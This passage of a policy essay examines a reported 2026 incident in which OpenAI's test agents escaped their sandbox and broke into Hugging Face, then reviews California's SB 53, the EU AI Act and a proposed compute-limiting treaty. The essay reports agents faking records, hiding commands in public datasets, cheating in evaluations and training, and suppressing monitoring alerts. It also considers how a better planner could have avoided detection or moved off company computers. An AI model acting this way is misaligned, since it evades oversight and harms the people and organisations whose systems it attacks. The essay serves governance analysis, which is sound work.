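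### The pessimistic and optimistic readings

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Pessimists can point to the delays in the table and to how quickly the agents organised themselves. They can also point out that the attack was not a one-off. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten further websites for unauthorised messages, although this did not amount to hacking. On one of the sites already known, a wiki, agents had swapped tips on cheating in their evaluations, according to Fortune (2026).

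Optimists answer that the defences eventually worked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intruders. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role the day after it linked them to the break-in. By 25 July it had shut down the research model and stopped training it. It also brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still running.

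OpenAI also found that fairly simple measures help. Giving the models the same instructions and software that ordinary users get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning, which OpenAI has since deployed, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The break-in also had a political effect, because it gave people something concrete to worry about. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. In September, technology leaders called for AI development to slow down, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the UN Security Council to set international standards. Blumenthal is pressing for compulsory independent audits. The break-in was not the only cause, since Bacon links the call for a slowdown to an essay by Amodei.

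### Would a better planner have made the same mistakes?

The agents were detected largely because they were noisy. They crashed OpenAI's software store, which is how OpenAI learned that they had taken it over. A better planner would have kept its traffic low enough for the store to keep working, if only because it needed the store. At Hugging Face, the agents took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), and they used public datasets to pass commands and results. A patient intruder could have taken far fewer actions over a longer period. But these agents had limited budgets, and even a good planner may have to be noisy when it is short of time.

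The agents were also easy to trace. They kept stolen credentials in an outside account that OpenAI's staff could inspect, and Hugging Face's investigators found both that account and the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. A planner that wanted to stay anonymous would have avoided leaving at least some of these traces.

Luck also played a part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know which one. Activity had therefore already dropped sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

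The inquiry afterwards relied on the agents having no reason to hide from people. They wrote out their plans in readable form and did not alter their written reasoning even when they were faking records. This did not conflict with their goal, so a better planner with the same goal might have left the same trail. But a system with a goal that people would try to stop would have a reason to conceal it. OpenAI's new monitor has the same weakness, because it works best on systems that reason openly about what they are doing.

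The final shutdown did not depend on mistakes, because OpenAI owned the computers and could turn the tests off. But that works only while a system stays on those computers. The agents had days of internet access and controlled a rented machine outside the company. They probably could not have run a large model on that machine, and there is no sign that they tried. A better planner with the goal of surviving would have treated moving off OpenAI's computers as urgent.

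Better planning could also have made this incident less harmful. An agent that realized the scorer was imaginary would have submitted its flag and passed. OpenAI would have recorded an excellent result and Hugging Face's weekend would not have been disrupted, but nobody would have received a warning.

On balance, the pessimists are right about detection. A sealed environment, an emergency repair and a team of responders all failed against agents whose larger plans were often poor. The agents' numbers and speed seem to have made up for much of their poor judgement, so institutions could be outplanned before any single system plans better than they do.

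The break-in is weaker evidence that no safeguard could have worked. The agents shared one set of credentials for the store, and OpenAI let the test continue after the first alert and restarted testing two days after it found the takeover. Not For Private Gain stresses that employees made each of these decisions. More cautious people could have decided differently, and on 27 June they would only have had to stop a test.

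### What a warning teaches

In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it used to treat misalignment largely as a research question. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the opposite of what they did in June. It is also adding separate layers of isolation, so that a single flaw no longer lets an agent escape. These measures make sense while people can still understand what the agents are doing, but they protect less against a system that can find several flaws at once and account for how the alerts work.

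The lesson about training may matter more. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not allowed to see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Stronger containment does not remove this habit. Training away the cheating that developers catch is not enough either, because training still rewards the cheating they miss.

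Outsiders cannot yet judge whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, among other things, which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and they had agreed with OpenAI to leave both questions out. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their edits to the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

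If break-ins like this one stop, developers may have learned to train and contain their systems, or the systems may have become better at avoiding notice. Public incident counts would look the same in both cases, so people would need some way to look inside the companies to tell which had happened.

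## Laws in California and the European Union that rely on reports and penalties

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two laws on the most capable AI models were already in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act had applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Both laws require companies to assess the risks of their own models and disclose what they find, and allow fines for companies that don't, but neither bans dangerous models.

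The case for this approach is that governments know too little to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, warns that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast. This approach was also politically feasible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

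Laws that rely on reports and penalties work only if authorities can identify the developers and models that matter, observe what they do, and deter developers from breaking the rules. Each step of the two laws depends on at least one of these abilities.

| Step | SB 53 | EU AI Act | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can add smaller models | Compute identifies the dangerous models |
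| Disclosure | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | Technical documents for the authorities, and a public summary of training data | The company understands its model and describes it honestly |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | Somebody notices the incident |
| Inspection | No state power to test models | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The model behaves normally during tests |
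| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company fears the fine and can control the model |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | |

Companies that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How each law counts training compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material change. The EU Act also counts cumulative compute, and its preamble includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations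 poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less. California's threshold may therefore miss some of the most capable models.

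According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, which makes it roughly comparable with California's count. But the two could still differ when a company keeps training an old model and releases the result under a new name. If the original run used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the later training used 5 × 10²⁵, each would be below California's threshold, but SB 53 adds them together, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue training older models in this way.

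Nesov also points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. Its smaller models are still exempt from the main duties, because the law requires safety reports and incident reports only for frontier models. For other models, it only encourages companies to report incidents.

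A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many more models, and Anthropic has recommended it for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But a lower threshold would help only until more efficient training brings capable models below it. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, one such improvement would reduce that to California's threshold of 10²⁶, three would reduce it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a fourth would take it below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

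Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects compute to become an even worse guide. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its research. Developers would still need compute for experiments and synthetic data, but neither threshold counts the experiments.

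Both laws allow for revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself and can already designate a model below that threshold, for instance because of the model's abilities or number of users. This makes the EU's rules more adaptable, provided the Commission learns that the smaller model exists.

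### What companies have to report

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, including by evading the developer's control, and what it will do about that risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must also cover models that the company uses internally, and the company must send the state a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

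The company then has to follow its own framework, so a broken promise can lead to a fine. But the company also writes the promises, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause at certain danger levels.

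SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. McCandlish attributes this to the law's compute threshold. KQED cites the law's exemption for safety evaluations and the fact that the break-in injured no one and caused no catastrophe. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly describes the reporting duty as covering death, injury or damage above $1 billion.

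Both descriptions leave out part of the law. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exemption for evaluations belongs to this clause and covers only those designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents faked records to fool an imaginary scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue about whether the clause covers this, and that doubt gives a company a reason to stay silent.

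The EU's reporting duty has a different gap. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. Developers' most capable models tend to be ones they have not yet released, so the exemption applies where loss of control may be most likely to begin.

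Even if California law had clearly required a report, OpenAI could legally have filed it as late as 4 August. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. After the break-in, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

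### Inspection and fines

California relies heavily on people inside the companies to report dangers. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they warn the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Under the law, the state receives reports but cannot demand to test a model. Two newer laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors, should help with this.

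The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand information from a company, appoint independent experts and test a model directly, including through access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The fines differ just as much. Suppose skipping a required test saves a company 50 million dollars or euros. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the company would still save $49 million if it were certain to pay the full fine. Under the EU Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, so skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full fine were above about 8% (50/600). In California, bad publicity and the threat of stricter laws probably deter companies more than the fine does.

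### When the model also plans around the rule

So far, the party trying to avoid the rules has been a company, whose managers might hide a test result or keep a training run just under the threshold. Regulators have long experience with similar behaviour in banks and drug companies. How well the three assumptions hold changes when the model is also trying to avoid the rules.

Identifying models and their developers is the part of these laws that would keep working best, at least at first. A model cannot change how much compute was used to train it, and the company's bills and chip purchases leave records the model cannot reach. Identification becomes harder once agents act on the internet. For example, it took outside researchers to link the probing of the US Department of Education's website to OpenAI.

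Observation is much weaker. A company can report only what it knows, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. More directly, the model might interfere with the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general points to a case OpenAI itself reported in October, when it found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company in that position could comply with SB 53 in good faith and still send the state inaccurate information.

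Fines do not deter the model itself, because they take money from shareholders, and a misaligned model's behavior need not depend on shareholders' losses. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a larger fine gives the company a reason not to build it, but cannot make the model safer once it is built.

These weaknesses make each other worse. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, so if a model hides an incident well enough, the deadline never starts, however large the fine is.

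### Courts acting after the harm

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

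Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, that would support the view that more cautious people could have prevented the attack.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Prosecutors who can demand answers may therefore learn much more than the public does from voluntary disclosure, though they still depend on what OpenAI noticed.

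The fines are small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

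Nonprofits have sued to halt the development of more capable systems. A court order to stop would take effect before the worst harm, but courts generally want evidence that serious harm is likely, and the clearest evidence tends to come from accidents. This can work if the first accidents are small. Once people have lost control of a system, however, its developer could not carry out such an order.

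### Rost's argument from cognitive comparability

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a more general reason to expect oversight to fail. He argues that theories of government take for granted a rough parity of thinking between those who govern and those they govern. To examine this, he sets out six requirements for an institution with authority over people:

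- *Legitimacy*: people can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- *Accountability*: it has to explain itself and can face consequences.
- *Corrigibility*: people can correct it or shut it down.
- *Non-domination*: people can contest and control its power over them, even if it never abuses that power.
- *Subsidiarity*: it handles only matters that lower levels of government cannot.
- *Resilience*: the wider system keeps working if it fails.

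Rost first applies six requirements to existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, where the experts know more than their overseers but not vastly more. He then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited legal role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. In that case, four of the six requirements fail for structural reasons. Better institutions might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because people could not follow the AI's reasons even with full access to them, and could not effectively contest the decisions of a permanently more capable system.

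Rost's argument applies only in part to SB 53 and the EU Act, because it concerns an AI that governs people, while these laws have people govern AI companies. A model being tested in a laboratory has no claim to authority that would need legitimacy, and no public mandate that subsidiarity could limit. Non-domination, however, becomes relevant if a system acquires real power over people, whether or not a law granted it.

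Of the lessons from central banks, the one about accountability applies best here. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but a legislature can still question its leaders and replace them, so one weak check does not ruin the others. Rost argues that with a far more capable AI, the checks weaken together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what it is doing. SB 53 has the same weakness, because company tests, incident reports and warnings from employees all depend on somebody at the company noticing the problem. If each of these three checks missed 20% of dangerous cases, all three would miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their failures were independent, but 20% if they missed the same cases.

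The problem of corrigibility also applies under regulation. An AI capable of resisting correction can be corrected only if it accepts correction willingly or cannot get around the constraints on it. Rost points out that willing acceptance would require people to have solved alignment. Nobody has shown how to build constraints that such a capable system could not get around. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so a misaligned model under regulation would be harder to oversee than the one he describes.

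However, Rost calls the difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it nearly true by definition that the checks fail. Premise 4 is similarly true by definition if "outplan" means winning. The open questions are when a real system would reach that point and whether overseers could delay it with better tools, including AI tools of their own.

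### Regulating companies, chips and money

The usual reply is that the law does not have to outplan a model, because it acts on companies and data centres. Companies have offices, bank accounts and managers who can be taken to court, and data centres are full of expensive chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that authorities can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit. An inspector can check how many chips a company owns, or whether it has switched them off, without understanding the model.

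This is a good reply before the threshold, when the law only has to restrain people, and it can also hold for some time afterwards. OpenAI permanently ended the July attack by stopping tests on its own computers, and a court or regulator could have ordered it to stop them.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout development and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of these measures is law yet, and Congress may block them. A draft federal bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

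However, companies and chips may become harder to watch. If a dangerous model needs less compute each year, smaller and less conspicuous data centres will be enough to train it. One reply to backslashN concludes from Anthropic's figures that secret projects are easier than supporters of international agreements had assumed. Nesov is less pessimistic, because much depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. As companies hand more of their research and monitoring to AI, a regulator who questions managers may also be relying on what AI systems told those managers.

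Officials would also find it hard to know when to order an emergency shutdown. They can see that a data centre is running, but not whether the model inside is hiding something, and a model that plans well would try not to give them a reason to act. A fixed limit on training avoids this problem because inspectors only have to check whether a company has exceeded it. The limit has to be low enough to prevent anyone from training the dangerous model, and governments have to agree on it while they can still enforce it.

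## A proposed treaty to stop training before dangerous models exist

Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty around a limit of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is well past the threshold. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the treaty treats any run that breaks its limits as an attempt to build one.

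The treaty's main strength against the five-step argument is that it would apply before AI plans better than humans, when inspectors only have to outplan people who hide chips or train in secret.

### What the treaty would ban and what it would allow

The draft measures computing power in H100s, after a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
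|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared data centre that inspectors monitor |
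| Running existing models | Allowed |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Scher and colleagues chose it because they think models trained with that much compute are safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and navies scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

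Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking them is feasible because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips, which gives them a reason to join.

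Chip limits alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same chips. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

A council would run the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could add others later. Penalties would start with sanctions, and the draft allows sabotage or military force as a last resort.

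### Why the limit applies to training

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives this difference as a reason for governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Inspectors can find the data centres that train frontier models, but they could not realistically watch every small cluster that might run one.

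Deleting a dangerous model after training would not solve the problem. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. A country could delete every copy in good faith and still be unable to prove it to a rival, so the rival would have a reason to keep a dangerous model of its own.

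Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to develop another model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. AI that automates AI research therefore counts, even if it would never attack anyone.

The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That reasoning is already somewhat out of date, since agents now finish many of OpenAI's research tasks alone. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether inspectors should monitor how people use some of today's models, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

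### How quickly a compute limit could wear out

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs *C*₀ FLOP today and the yearly factor is *r*, then after *t* years it needs

C = C₀ / rᵗ.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. Training it would still be illegal under the treaty. Training it secretly on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that inspectors would not monitor, would also be impractical because it would take more than seven years.

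If the compute needed to train the model falls tenfold each year, it reaches the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years and 10²³ after three. The same 16 chips could then train the model in about 73 days. If the compute needed falls 60-fold each year, the top of Barnett's range, the chips would need about eight hours after three years.

A compute limit can therefore work for many years or hardly at all, depending on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed, a rate that researchers do not know well. Progress would probably slow under the treaty, since the estimates come from a period when companies could experiment freely on huge numbers of chips. But average rates hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven.

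The treaty's technical staff could respond by lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. If progress continued long enough, someone could train a dangerous model on a consumer graphics card, and Barnett thinks control through compute would then probably be infeasible.

### Which failures governments could undo

More efficient algorithms are one of 15 developments that Barnett thinks could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He sorts these into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each development.

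| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners tricking the monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
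| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a US–China war | Company influence; states refusing inspection; states unwilling to enforce the rules |

All five of the nearly irreversible failures are technical, while three of the four reversible ones are political. A government that refuses inspections can still agree to them after a disaster, but an algorithm stays known once researchers have discovered it. Waiting for political support is therefore risky, because the treaty may no longer be workable by the time leaders want it.

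The failures also make one another worse. Barnett thinks eight of the other 14 failures make states more likely to refuse inspection. For example, when small clusters become dangerous, inspectors must visit more sites, including military ones that governments don't want to open.

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he works at the institute that drafted the treaty, so his paper is not independent support for it. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should therefore act early. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty would justify acting early at almost any time, including years before there was any danger.

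### Checking data centres and finding secret ones

A secret programme could use chips inside a declared data centre or chips that inspectors do not know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to check declared data centres.

In one method, the owner records every job the chips run, and inspectors rerun some of them to check the entries. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would take about 280,000 hours to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run.

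Another method limits the speed of connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The chips could still run existing models but would be inefficient at large training runs. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and does not require inspectors to see anyone's code.

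Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay would show roughly how far away each chip was. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers, and today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from doing so. Capable AI makes this problem worse, because a government that wanted to cheat could use agents like those in the July break-in to attack the monitoring software.

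Most of these methods still need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras today. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch those chips off.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to use size and electricity use to find sites with 100,000 H100s easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 1,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's limit in about 12 days. Supplying it would not be hard, because it would need at most 1% of the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate have already been smuggled into China.

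However, the limit is deliberately low, so passing it is not dangerous in itself. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That would give spies and informers time to discover the project, as long as algorithms did not improve much in the meantime.

The treaty also relies on monitoring AI researchers and protecting those who report violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Governments could notice if many of these people disappeared into a secret programme. Inspectors could interview researchers, and anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would work less well against a handful of researchers trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers.

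Members could also request a surprise inspection. If every member of the council agreed, the inspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence services. A refusal would look suspicious, and that suspicion could bring down the treaty even if nobody had cheated.

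### Would the United States and China agree?

Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty. They think that would change if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power stations.

Neither the United States nor China gains much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Inspections can reassure a government that would stop if its rivals did, but a government that expects to win the race and control the result has little reason to sign the treaty.

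Cold War treaties show that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the two sides made hundreds of inspection visits to each other's sites in the first few years. But warheads and missiles already existed and were feared when those negotiations began, while the proposed AI treaty would ban models that do not exist yet and that both parties hope to profit from.

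START I also took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by only a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5 × 10²¹ after nine years, which is below even the treaty's monitoring threshold. Governments would have to negotiate an AI treaty much faster than START I or slow AI development in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues therefore suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The two governments could begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Next they could tell each other where their large data centres are and announce big training runs in advance, with limits to come later. A 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons provides a small precedent. The early stages would be useful even if the full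 treaty never followed, because each side would know more about what the other was doing.

Taiwan also complicates the treaty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the treaty on nuclear weapons.

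### The power of the enforcers

The treaty would let the United States and China change its terms by agreeing between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Governments would track what AI researchers were working on and could punish them for banned research.

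Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history with almost no public oversight.

This reply is only partly convincing. It compares the treaty with a world in which somebody succeeds in aligning superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues do not think developers are on course to do that. If they are right, the main danger of continuing development is that nobody will be in control. That is a good reason for the treaty, but it does not make the council safer. The rivalry between the council's two founding members would help, since each could veto the other's proposals, but it would not protect smaller countries from rules that suited both.

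Some of these powers are easier to limit than others. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity learn little about anyone's opinions or private life. Monitoring researchers is more intrusive, and the definition of banned research would probably have to change often. A treaty with weaker research limits would be less open to abuse, but its compute limit would become ineffective sooner.

### The benefits people would give up

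A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues list this among the treaty's drawbacks, along with losses for industry and investors. The treaty would reduce this loss by letting people keep using existing models and develop AI for particular purposes. But some of the most valuable uses, such as general help with scientific research, depend on the broad abilities that the treaty would stop developers from improving.

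Whether the treaty is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, or who expects AI to change society as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could reasonably reject a decades-long halt.

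A shorter halt would be less of a burden. Some AI companies hope to use AI itself to solve alignment, which might take only a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first systems able to do the research might be misaligned, and weaker systems might not be good enough. They concede that a five-year pause could still reduce the risk substantially. They think governments should prepare for a long halt and end it early if the research goes well. This is sensible as long as someone has agreed beforehand what would count as success. The draft suggests some conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but leaves the details open.

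### What governments have asked for so far

AI became a major subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributes this to incidents in which AI escaped human control and to warnings from people inside AI companies. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for AI to stay under human direction and control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and names the leaders, who include those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa but not those of the United States or China.

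The signatories want compulsory testing before companies release a model, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The draft treaty is very different because it would stop training before dangerous models exist. Once a model has crossed a threshold, somebody has already trained it, and nobody could verify that every copy was gone.

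The same week, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he runs. He asked every country to go further by licensing AI development and halting work on the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that improves itself.

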